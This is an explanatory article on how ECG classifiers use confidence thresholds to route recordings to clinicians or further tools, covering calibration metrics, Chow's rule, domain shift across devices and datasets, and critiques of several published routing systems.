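# Confidence-based routing in ECG classifiers when devices, sampling rates and patients change

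## ECG recordings, classifier confidence and calibration

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the skin. An ECG classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a trace one or more labels, such as "normal" or "atrial fibrillation". Because classifiers make mistakes, a clinic may use confidence-based routing, which means accepting the answers that have a high confidence score and sending the other recordings to a clinician, a larger model or further tests. This only works if a given score means the same thing at the clinic (the target site) as it did where the developers built the model and chose the cut-off score (the source site). Any difference between the data at the two sites is called a domain shift, whether it comes from a new brand of recorder or an older group of patients.

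### What an ECG shows

Every heartbeat produces roughly the same pattern on the trace. A small bump, the P wave, marks the electrical activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow spike after it, the QRS complex, marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. A broader T wave follows as the ventricles recover. Cardiologists read the rhythm, the pattern of beats over time, mainly from the spacing of the QRS complexes and whether a P wave precedes each one. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire chaotically, so the P waves disappear and the spacing becomes irregular. A beat that starts in the ventricles comes early and has a wide QRS complex.

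A lead is one view of the heart's electrical activity. The standard hospital ECG derives twelve leads from ten electrodes, and a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart may be clear in the leads that face that wall but faint in the others. The sampling rate is the number of voltage measurements per second, in hertz (Hz). Ten seconds at 500 Hz gives a network 5,000 measurements per lead. A QRS complex lasting a tenth of a second spans 50 measurements at 500 Hz and about 13 at 128 Hz.

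Hospital machines take a short twelve-lead recording, often ten seconds, while the patient lies still. A Holter recorder is a portable device worn for a day or more, usually with two or three leads. It keeps recording while the patient sleeps or climbs stairs, and when electrodes come loose. Handheld devices record one lead, typically between the two hands, for about half a minute when the user chooses. Adhesive patches also record one lead, from the chest, for days. A change of device therefore usually also changes the leads, posture, noise and patients.

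### From a trace to a confidence score

A classification network ends by computing one raw number, $z_k$, for each label $k$. If every recording has exactly one correct label, the softmax function turns the raw numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for "normal rhythm", "atrial fibrillation" and "other rhythm" become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the label with the largest share, "normal rhythm", and its confidence is that share, 0.67.

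Many ECGs have several correct labels at once. Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, counted the labels in PTB-XL, a large public collection of hospital ECGs with 71 possible statements per recording. Of 21,837 recordings, only 705 had a single statement, while 11,247 had two and 4,771 had four or more. (Rhythm statements alone are a different matter: 20,923 of the recordings had exactly one.) For such data a network scores each label separately with the sigmoid function,

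$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

and the scores no longer have to add up to one. Each label then has its own confidence, which is $p_k$ if the classifier reports the finding as present and $1 - p_k$ if it reports it as absent. Anyone who wants one confidence for the whole recording has to choose a way of combining them, for example by taking the lowest.

The way classifiers are trained gives a reason to read these scores as probabilities. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer (Strodthoff and colleagues used the version for separate yes-or-no labels). The average penalty over a population is smallest when each score equals the true frequency of the label among recordings that look like the one being scored, so a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data would output that probability.

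Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, and they are often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training recordings correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the raw outputs larger. Doubling outputs of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the largest softmax share from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the label. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier's confidence is scaled. Softmax also makes the shares of the available labels add up to 1, so a trace that fits none of them, or pure noise, can still get a high score for one label.

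### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 90% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 should be correct. Calibration depends on the population as well as the classifier, so the same network can be well calibrated at one hospital and badly calibrated at another.

To measure it, an evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $b$ with $n_b$ predictions, the mean confidence $\text{conf}(b)$ with the accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by bin size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap:

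$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr| \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_b \bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In this invented example, two classifiers, A and B, classify 100 recordings and have the same distribution of confidence. There are two possible labels, so the larger score is never below 0.5.

| Confidence | Recordings | Mean confidence | Correct, classifier A | Correct, classifier B |
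| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 45 | 48 |

Classifier A has accuracies of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 in the three bins, so its gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06. Its ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.07$ and its MCE is 0.10. Classifier B has gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Its ECE is also $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, but its MCE is worse, at 0.20. Both classifiers label 77 recordings correctly.

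Suppose a router accepts every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9. With classifier A, 5 of the 50 accepted predictions are wrong, or 10%. With classifier B, 2 of 50 are wrong, or 4%. Classifier B is much safer for routing even though its MCE is worse, and the two have the same ECE. Calibration above the threshold matters most for routing, and an average over all bins can hide miscalibration there. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out.

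The Brier score avoids bins. For a yes-or-no label it is the mean squared distance between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

With more than two labels, evaluators sum the squared distances over the labels before averaging. If every recording in the table has the mean confidence of its bin, classifier A has a Brier score of 0.163 and classifier B 0.141, where lower is better. The Brier score depends on calibration and also on the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones, which calibration alone does not require. For example, if 10% of recordings in a population show atrial fibrillation, a classifier that outputs a probability of 0.10 for every recording is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.09 looks good, but a router cannot use its output to separate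 easy recordings from hard ones because every recording has the same score.

### Ambiguous signals and unfamiliar signals

A low confidence score can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers on ECG and other body signals, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that would remain even with the best possible model and unlimited training data. A disconnected lead causes it, because the recording no longer contains the information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between trace and label, which can happen because the training set was small, the model is the wrong kind, or the new data differ from the old. The review classes baseline drift and mains hum as sources of epistemic uncertainty, since they obscure the signal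 without destroying it, along with using a classifier on different people or different hardware.

Domain shift largely involves epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary network's confidence measures poorly. De Jong and colleagues point out that a standard network gives one estimate and does not account for other models that would have fitted the training data equally well. Those models might give very different predictions for a trace from an unfamiliar recorder, but the single network's confidence score does not reflect this, so it may be high even when the prediction is wrong.

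De Jong and colleagues conclude that routers cannot yet choose where to send a recording by the kind of uncertainty it carries, because current methods cannot estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately in classification. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and high aleatoric uncertainty can mask epistemic uncertainty altogether. Separate estimates would help because the two kinds call for different responses. If the signal itself is ambiguous, a clinician who looks at the same trace can do no better, and the patient needs another recording or a different test. If the trace is merely unlike the training data, a clinician or a better model may well settle it. De Jong and colleagues add that the aleatoric estimate also comes from an imperfect model, so a clinician may in practice be able to read a trace to which the model assigns high aleatoric uncertainty.

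The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the set-up. The reviewers note that heavier filtering or fewer input features reduce epistemic uncertainty but increase aleatoric uncertainty. By the same logic, a model that gets one lead instead of twelve has less to learn, but it cannot tell some diagnoses apart however well it learns.

### Shifts in inputs, prevalence and labelling

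A collection of ECGs is a sample from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is the trace and $y$ is its label. A domain shift is any change in that distribution. Three kinds of shift matter for confidence, and each causes different problems.

In an input shift, the traces change. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adapting ECG models to new data, distinguishes population shifts, which alter the overall mix of traces $P(x)$, from sensor shifts, which alter how a given diagnosis looks, $P(x \mid y)$. It also lists changes in recording context, such as rest, exercise or surgery. Even if the relation between trace and diagnosis stays the same, a new mix of traces can harm calibration when it includes traces for which the model has not learned that relation, because a model learns it only where it has data.

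A prevalence shift, which Vavaroutas and colleagues call a label shift, is a change in how common each diagnosis is, $P(y)$, while the ECGs for each diagnosis look the same as before. It can make even a perfect model's scores wrong. The probability that an irregular trace is atrial fibrillation depends partly on how common atrial fibrillation is among the people tested, so a score that was right in a cardiology ward is too high in a screening programme, where it is less common. The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule.

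A shift in labelling practice changes what counts as the correct answer, $P(y \mid x)$, even if the traces and patients stay the same. Two hospitals may use different thresholds for a borderline finding, or one may rely on the recorder's automatic reading. Practice can also vary within a single dataset. In *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) report that cardiologists wrote 67% of the initial reports and ECG machines generated 31%, with the machine share rising towards the end of the collection period. They also converted the wording of the reports into likelihoods, such as 15% for "cannot rule out" and 50% for "probably". A classifier trained on yes-or-no versions of these labels can be calibrated only to that mixture of readers and rules.

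### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments on these questions use a handful of public collections, many of them on PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings.

- The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, with two leads at 360 Hz, from portable tape recorders of the 1970s. Moody and Mark (2005), in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, warn against reading prevalence off it, since its makers picked 25 of the recordings for their uncommon arrhythmias.
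- The MIT-BIH Supraventricular Arrhythmia Database adds 78 half-hour recordings, which its makers chose, according to PhysioNet, to supply more examples of rhythm disturbances that start above the ventricles. It has two leads at 128 Hz, as *An End-to-End Cardiac Arrhythmia Recognition Method with an Effective DenseNet Model* describes it.
- INCART, from St Petersburg, consists of 75 half-hour excerpts from 32 Holter recordings. Unusually for Holter data it has all twelve leads, at 257 Hz. The patients were undergoing tests for coronary artery disease, as PhysioNet's *St.-Petersburg Institute of Cardiological Technics 12-lead Arrhythmia Database* records.
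- PTB-XL contains ten-second, twelve-lead hospital ECGs from machines made by the company Schiller. The release by Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022), which leaves out duplicates, has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, at 500 Hz and in a reduced 100 Hz version. The machines originally sampled at 400 Hz and the curators resampled upwards, so the 500 Hz files contain no finer detail than 400 Hz can capture.
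- CinC 2017, the dataset of a public competition on detecting atrial fibrillation, has 8,528 single-lead recordings from a handheld device, with an average length of 32.5 seconds.
- VitalDB is a collection of patient-monitor signals, ECG among them, from people undergoing surgery.
- Icentia11k has long single-lead recordings from a wearable chest patch, from about 11,000 patients.

Researchers often simulate a change of site by training on one of these datasets and testing on another, which changes many things at once. The two MIT-BIH collections differ in sampling rate (360 Hz for the Arrhythmia Database, 128 Hz for the Supraventricular one), in their mix of rhythms and in how they were labelled. Two cardiologists reviewed each recording in the Arrhythmia Database, while a medical student corrected the output of a Holter scanner for the Supraventricular one. Vavaroutas and colleagues observe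 that hardware, sampling rate and demographics often change together in ECG data generally. A drop in accuracy or calibration between two datasets is therefore good evidence that the classifier does not transfer, but rather weak evidence about which change caused the drop.

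## How a confidence threshold routes an ECG

A router compares a score, usually the classifier's confidence, with a threshold. The clinic accepts predictions that score at or above the threshold and sends all other recordings to another destination. A developer can calculate the threshold if they know how much harm accepted wrong predictions cause and how much time or money the destination uses.

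### Chow's rule

The calculation goes by the name of Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose that an accepted wrong answer costs $E$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the classifier's preferred label is correct with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

$$(1-p)E < R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

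The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio $c = R/E$. If one accepted error is as bad as 50 reviews, $c$ is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates the same problem using a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $c$ for a rejection. It also lets $c$ vary between inputs, which would suit a clinic where a day-long Holter recording takes longer to review than a ten-second trace.

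The rule works as long as each recording's score falls on the correct side of the threshold, even if the score is not an accurate probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two labels and $c = 0.2$, where the rule accepts the positive label whenever its probability is above 0.8. True values of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

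Reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If the reviewer is wrong on a share $e$ of the recordings sent for review, a review costs $R + eE$ on average, and the threshold becomes $1 - c - e$. With $c = 0.02$ and $e = 0.05$, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93.

Some errors can also be worse than others. Suppose a clinic considers a missed case of atrial fibrillation as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm as bad as 10. If $q$ is the probability of atrial fibrillation, accepting "no atrial fibrillation" is better than a review when $100q < 1$, or $q < 0.01$. Accepting "atrial fibrillation" is better when $10(1-q) < 1$, or $q > 0.90$. The clinic should then require a confidence of 0.99 for the negative answer and 0.90 for the positive one, which a router with a single threshold cannot do.

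All of this assumes that the score is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice, and proposes choosing thresholds under limits on the share of rejected cases instead. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows where the difficulty lies when the cost of an answer is its cross-entropy. Write $\eta^*(x)$ for the true label probabilities of trace $x$ and $\eta(x)$ for the classifier's estimates. The expected loss is then

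$$H\bigl(\eta^*(x)\bigr) + \text{KL}\bigl(\eta^*(x)\,\|\,\eta(x)\bigr)$$

and the best rule sends the trace on when this sum exceeds $c$. The entropy $H$ is large when the trace itself is ambiguous. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the classifier's estimates are from the truth. A router has only $\eta(x)$, so it cannot calculate the divergence.

To get around this, developers usually run the classifier on held-out recordings with known labels and pick a threshold that keeps the accepted-case error, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, low enough. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022) note in *SCRIB* that this method requires only that the scores rank recordings correctly. The chosen threshold then has no fixed meaning as a probability, and it may stop working where the scores are distributed differently.

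### DeepArrhythmia: sending a segment for richer evidence

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends difficult segments for further automatic measurement. The system gives each heartbeat in a ten-second segment one of four labels: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an early beat from above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic (an early beat from the ventricles) or fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). Its central component is a language model with four billion parameters that also takes images and ECG signals as input.

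1. A peak detector finds the tip of each QRS complex, which gives the position of every beat.
2. The model labels the beats from minimal evidence, which consists of the signal, a picture of the trace and the beat positions. The confidence $c_k$ of beat $k$ is its largest softmax share over the four labels.
3. The router averages the confidences of the $K$ beats in the segment:

$$C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

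4. If $C_{\text{seg}}$ is at or above the dataset's threshold, the system keeps the labels.
5. If it is below, one tool computes 23 measurements per beat, such as the intervals to neighbouring beats and the height of the peak, and another describes the shape of the beats in words. The model then labels the segment again using this richer evidence.

In one MIT-BIH segment with 13 beats, the model first called every beat normal, with a mean confidence of 0.9894. This was just below the threshold of 0.9905, so the segment went to the tools, and the model then changed the eighth beat to supraventricular, which matches the database's label. Because the threshold is so close to 1, a single low-confidence beat can send a segment to the tools. If the other twelve beats here had a confidence of 1, one beat below about 0.88 would be enough.

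To set each threshold, Li and colleagues held out a tenth of the training subjects, ran the minimal and rich models on them, and kept the threshold with the highest Micro-F1. Since each beat has one label, Micro-F1 is essentially the share of beats that the system labels correctly. The procedure does not penalize use of the extra tools. If the scores were true probabilities, Chow's rule would give a threshold of 0.9905 for an error 106 times as bad as a review, but Li and colleagues did not choose it for that reason.

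The table gives the thresholds and the results on test subjects from the same dataset. "Minimal" and "Rich" are models that always use one kind of evidence.

| Dataset | Threshold | ECE | Segments sent on | Micro-F1, minimal | Micro-F1, rich | Micro-F1, routed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 0.991 | 0.058 | 47.4% | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular | 0.981 | 0.029 | 43.4% | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.953 |
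| INCART | 0.994 | 0.024 | 31.3% | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| VitalDB | 0.985 | 0.042 | 17.1% | 0.923 | 0.911 | 0.922 |

Routing roughly matches the better of the two fixed policies on every dataset, but it saves little time. On MIT-BIH, a segment takes 3.58 seconds with routing, compared with 3.89 seconds with rich evidence and 2.83 seconds with minimal evidence.

The share of segments sent on is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison on the MIT-BIH test set, Li and colleagues count 2,954 of 4,198 segments (70%) sent to the tools, and they do not explain why this differs from 47.4%. Their figures for tool use support the higher number. An accepted segment uses two tools (the peak detector and the confidence calculator) and a segment sent on uses four, so the reported average of 3.41 implies that about 70% of segments were sent on. The same calculation gives about 60%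 on the Supraventricular database, 54% on INCART and 26% on VitalDB, all well above the rates in the table. If the router sent segments to a clinician, a discrepancy this large would change how many staff were needed.

The ECE values give little information about the scores near the thresholds, even though they look good. Li and colleagues used ten equal-width bins, so all four thresholds fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1.0. The ECE therefore cannot show whether beats with a confidence of 0.995 are correct more often than beats at 0.985. On MIT-BIH, the ECE of 0.058 is about six times the distance between the threshold and 1.

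Li and colleagues reply that the score only needs to rank segments by difficulty, and it seems to do this well within each dataset. Depending on the dataset, the minimal model's accuracy is 0.81 to 0.91 on the quarter of segments with the lowest confidence and 0.97 to 1.00 on the rest. The router also sends segments that contain an abnormal beat to the tools 2.2 to 5.3 times as often as segments with only normal beats.

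### When richer evidence makes the answer worse

On VitalDB, the surgical dataset, the model that always used the extra evidence did worse than the model that never used it, with a Micro-F1 of 0.911 against 0.923. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 23 measurements alone. It labelled 71% of beats correctly on MIT-BIH but only 49% on VitalDB. They suggest that VitalDB's signals are of lower quality or its labels are noisier.

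The router limited the damage by sending relatively few VitalDB segments to the tools, but it did not choose them well. It sent only 42.8% of the segments that needed the tools and correctly held back 83.2% of those that did not.

Any routing score based on confidence has this limit. A low score suggests that the first answer may be wrong, but routing helps only if the second answer is better. If the first model errs with probability $e_1$ on a segment and the destination errs with probability $e_2$, sending the segment on is worthwhile only when $(e_1 - e_2)E > R$. Confidence estimates only $e_1$. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call confidence a practical proxy for whether the evidence is sufficient.

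They also tried other routers, but the differences were too small to favour any of the designs. Using the lowest beat confidence instead of the mean sent on 2,982 MIT-BIH segments instead of 2,954 and gave a Micro-F1 of 0.948 instead of 0.951. Two others, a router based on entropy and a logistic regression trained to make the routing decision, were compared on Macro-F1, an average over the labels with equal weight for rare and common ones. Both came within 0.8 points of the threshold router on the three datasets with reported figures. The logistic regression was slightly ahead on VitalDB, at 0.894 against 0.892.

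### Does a borrowed threshold cost at most 1.4 points?

Li and colleagues claim that using another dataset's threshold lowers Micro-F1 by at most 1.4 points. They varied the threshold from 0.98 to 1.0 on each test set, a range that includes the thresholds for all four datasets. Micro-F1 varied by 0.3 points on MIT-BIH, 0.2 on the Supraventricular database, 0.6 on INCART and 1.4 on VitalDB.

The conclusion holds for this experiment, in which only the threshold changed. The model still came from the same dataset as the test subjects, so its confidences had their usual distribution. A hospital that installs a finished system gets both the model and the threshold from another site, and the model's confidences may be higher or lower overall than they were there. If they rise enough, the router accepts everything, however well the threshold worked at the source site. On MIT-BIH, accepting everything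 would lower Micro-F1 from 0.951 to 0.917. The sweep omits this case because it stops at 0.98, where the router still sends many segments on.

The loss is also small because the two branches perform similarly. Sending a segment to the wrong branch usually changes few labels, and the rich model makes mistakes on hard segments too. Routing errors would matter more if segments were sent to a clinician who labelled every beat correctly. If the router then wrongly accepted the least certain quarter of segments, where the minimal model has an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.91, overall accuracy would be 2 to 5 percentage points lower than if the clinician had labelled them.

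Micro-F1 also understates the harm, because 68% to 88% of the beats in these datasets are normal. Accepting every minimal answer on MIT-BIH would lower Macro-F1 by 5.4 points (from 0.588 to 0.534) and Micro-F1 by 3.4 points.

Li and colleagues say that a new site could shift the distribution of confidence scores, and they leave thresholds based on a percentile of the incoming scores to future work. They also list domain shift as a limitation, because calibration may vary with devices, sampling rates, patients and noise. They did not measure calibration or routing rates after such a change.

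### Moving the whole system to another dataset

The closest they came was transferring the model and its threshold together to other datasets. They trained the system on one dataset and ran it, without adjustment, on a tenth of each of the other datasets' test sets. The table shows Micro-F1.

| Trained on | Tested on MIT-BIH | Tested on Supraventricular | Tested on INCART | Tested on VitalDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
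| MIT-BIH | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Supraventricular | 0.935 | 0.953 | 0.871 | 0.648 |
| INCART | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.979 | 0.674 |
| VitalDB | 0.584 | 0.094 | 0.721 | 0.902 |

The average was 0.947 when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 0.698 over the twelve transfers to other datasets, a loss of 25 points. Some transfers worked well, such as the one from the Supraventricular database to MIT-BIH. The transfer from VitalDB to the Supraventricular database failed almost completely, and Li and colleagues report that the VitalDB model assigned a single abnormal label far too often. About 68% of VitalDB's beats are normal, so labelling every beat normal would have done about as well on VitalDB as any of the three models trained on other datasets.

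Li and colleagues say that DeepArrhythmia degrades less than the baselines, and cite a mean of 0.457 for a conventional neural network. This does not hold on Micro-F1 for their other baseline, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) using hand-designed features, which averages 0.797 across its twelve transfers compared with DeepArrhythmia's 0.698. The support vector machine gets much of that score by labelling nearly everything normal, and its Macro-F1 drops from 0.649 to 0.294 in transfer. Li and colleagues are probably right that DeepArrhythmia is better at finding abnormal beats, although Micro-F1 does not show it.

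The experiment is strong evidence that the system as a whole does not transfer reliably, but it leaves unclear how much of the 25 points is due to the router. Li and colleagues did not report how many segments the router sent on in each transfer, or how the minimal and rich models performed on their own. If both models gave the wrong label, no threshold could have helped. If the rich model was still accurate but the minimal model had become overconfident, a better threshold might have recovered many of those points.

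### Sending recordings to a clinician

When an ECG is routed to a person, the classifier abstains and leaves the interpretation to them. *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms* (Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for detecting atrial fibrillation in single-lead recordings that patients make at home. It combines the outputs of several networks and gives no answer when confidence is low. In five-fold cross-validation on CinC 2017, abstention raised sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system finds) from 83.5% to 92.8%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, rose from 98.4% to 99.7%.

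The gain in sensitivity does not mean that the system found more cases, because the calculation leaves out recordings it did not answer, including those that show atrial fibrillation. If the system refuses 20 of 100 recordings with atrial fibrillation and has a sensitivity of 92.8% on the other 80, it finds about 74, fewer than the 83 or 84 it would find if it answered all 100. The remaining cases depend on the clinician. Accuracy after abstention therefore means little without the routing rate. Cross-validation within one collection also tests the threshold on the same type of device that the developers used to set it.

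An older study by Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Bayesian Neural Network for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification with Rejection*, shows the trade-off more fully. Their network chose between nine diagnoses for 12-lead recordings from 11 Chinese hospitals. They used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but Zhang and colleagues left it on and ran each recording through the network 50 times, which gave 50 slightly different sets of probabilities. The router averaged these and computed the entropy of the result:

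$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k$$

High entropy means that the probability is spread over several labels, so the router accepted a prediction only if the entropy was below a threshold. When the router accepted every prediction, the average F1 over the nine diagnoses was 0.66. The strictest threshold was 0.4, which corresponds to a split of about 86 to 14 between two labels. At that threshold, the average F1 rose to 0.87, but the router accepted only 45.3% of recordings, and clinicians would have to read the rest.

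Zhang and colleagues asked a cardiologist to review 60 of the errors. The 30 with the highest uncertainty mostly had heavy interference or a drifting baseline. Among the 30 with the lowest uncertainty, the main problem was the labels. In one case the cardiologist preferred the network's answer, and in another the recording showed two conditions but had only one label. Some confident "errors" may therefore be correct, which would make the measured error among accepted cases too high. Zhang and colleagues are also not sure how to set the threshold for unseen recordings. If it is too lenient, rejection does nothing, and if it is too strict, the system rarely answers.

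Lin and colleagues found that a single threshold can also distribute errors very unevenly across classes. They classified CinC 2017 recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise. A standard single-threshold method had to reject over 90% of recordings to keep the overall error among accepted recordings at 15%. The remaining errors were concentrated in certain classes, and class error rates exceeded the 15% target by an average of 46 percentage points across the four classes.

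Their alternative, SCRIB, sets a separate threshold for each label and sends a recording to a reviewer if more than one label passes. This reduced the average excess to 0.9 points. The reviewer also receives the labels that passed, which are the ones the classifier could not choose between. The thresholds come from a validation set, and the method assumes that new recordings have the same distribution. Lin and colleagues also tried repeated dropout on CinC 2017 and found that its confidence was negatively correlated with accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues' success with dropout evidently does not extend to every ECG classifier.

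### Sending a recording to a second network

Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, replace the confidence threshold with a second opinion. Their system is for public defibrillators, which must determine whether a shock could help. Chest compressions distort the ECG, so these devices normally prompt the rescuer to stop during the analysis, and longer pauses are associated with lower survival. Lim and colleagues want to classify the rhythm while compressions continue.

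The system uses three identical networks, one trained on equal numbers of shockable and non-shockable rhythms, one on 80% shockable rhythms and one on 80% non-shockable rhythms. The balanced network classifies the ECG first, and the network biased towards that class then classifies it again. If even the biased network gives a different answer, the evidence must be weak, and the system returns "indeterminate". Each network uses a threshold of 0.70 for its own yes-or-no answer, but the system abstains because the two answers differ, not because a score is low.

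Lim and colleagues trained the networks on public databases and tested them on 464 people from a defibrillator manufacturer's records, adding chest-compression artefacts from real resuscitations. When the artefact had the same power as the ECG (0 dB), 1.07% to 1.48% of segments were indeterminate. Specificity was at least 99.2% for normal rhythm and 95.5% for other non-shockable rhythms, which meets the American Heart Association's requirements of 99% and 95%. When the artefact had twice the power of the ECG (−3 dB), specificity fell below both requirements.

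The most useful result for routing comes from Lim and colleagues, who compared the cascade with other ways to abstain. They made each rule reject exactly as many segments as the cascade, so that no rule could look better by answering less often. The cascade had the lowest error among answered segments in all twelve test conditions. The next-best rule rejected the segments whose scores were nearest to the threshold. With compression artefact alone at 0 dB, the error was 2.82% for the cascade and 2.94% for this rule. In the noisiest condition, the error was 4.35% for the cascade and 4.82% for this rule.

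The cascade's advantage does not seem to come simply from using more networks, since a vote among all three did worse than using the single network's confidence. The advantage is small, averaging 0.25 percentage points, and the twelve conditions reuse the same people and artefacts.

Lim and colleagues also avoid the problem with sensitivity after abstention by counting an indeterminate result as "do not shock", which is an error if the person needed a shock. On this basis, the system detects 98.2% of ventricular fibrillation cases, and leaving out indeterminate results would raise the figure to 99.1%. How indeterminate results are counted matters more for cprINSIGHT, a commercial system they describe. It gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published accuracy covers only the rest.

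They propose that an indeterminate result should trigger a short pause in compressions to get a cleaner recording, but they have not tested this. The new recording could help when the original trace is too distorted for any reader, but the patient would go without compressions during the pause.

The best threshold can change with the software even when the data stay the same. When Lim and colleagues stored most of the network's weights at lower precision to save memory, the best threshold on the same validation data fell from 0.70 to 0.66. Accuracy hardly changed with the old threshold, but they recommend setting it again after any such compression.

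## What a fixed threshold needs in order to stay safe

Lim and colleagues' best threshold moved after a change to the software alone. A clinic that installs a finished ECG system changes much more, including the recorder and the patients, but usually keeps the source site's threshold. It expects the same accepted-case error and roughly the same number of reviews. It will get them only if three things are true of its own recordings:

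- wrong answers mostly score lower than right ones, so that a threshold can separate them;
- the answers above the threshold are as accurate as they were at the source site;
- the share of recordings below the threshold is about the same as it was there.

Each of these can fail while another holds. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a theoretical paper on moving routers to new data, therefore treats the accepted-case error and the acceptance rate at the target site as separate quantities to certify. A router that accepts nothing makes no accepted errors, so the paper sets such a router's error to infinity to ensure that it can never pass.

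### One threshold at three sites

In a hypothetical example, a router with a threshold of 0.95 handles 1,000 recordings at each of three sites. The classifier's scores are too high for its accuracy at one target site and too low at the other.

| Site | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-case error | Sent for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 800 | 16 | 2% | 200 |
| Overconfident target | 900 | 72 | 8% | 100 |
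| Underconfident target | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 |

At the overconfident site, 72 people get a wrong result that no clinician checks, compared with 16 at the source site. Some of them may go home with untreated atrial fibrillation, and others may start treatment for an arrhythmia they do not have. The staff may well be pleased with the system, because they have half as many reviews as they planned for.

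The underconfident site has three times as many reviews as planned. If each review takes three minutes, 600 reviews take 30 hours, instead of 10 hours for the planned 200. A clinic with staff for 200 reviews builds up a backlog of 400, and a patient with a dangerous rhythm may be anywhere in it.

The underconfident site accepts only four wrong answers, but its total number of wrong results also depends on how accurately reviewers read the recordings sent to them. If reviewers misread 5% of those recordings, the source site ends up with 16 wrong results from the classifier and 10 from reviewers, or 26 in total. The overconfident site has 72 + 5 = 77, and the underconfident site has 4 + 30 = 34. The underconfident site therefore has more wrong results than the source site because it sends more recordings to reviewers, even before they get tired or start to rush.

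The two failures also differ in how easily a clinic can detect them. Staff can easily count the recordings in the review queue, but to count accepted errors, someone has to check accepted recordings. A steady queue is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is still safe. For example, a fourth site could accept 800 recordings with 64 errors while its staff had exactly the workload they expected.

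### Calibration puts a floor under accuracy but does not limit reviews

Write $s$ for the confidence score and $\tau$ for the threshold. If the classifier is calibrated at the target site, averaging over all accepted answers gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s \ge \tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid s \ge \tau\,] \ge \tau$$

The accuracy of accepted answers equals their mean confidence, which is at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong on average.

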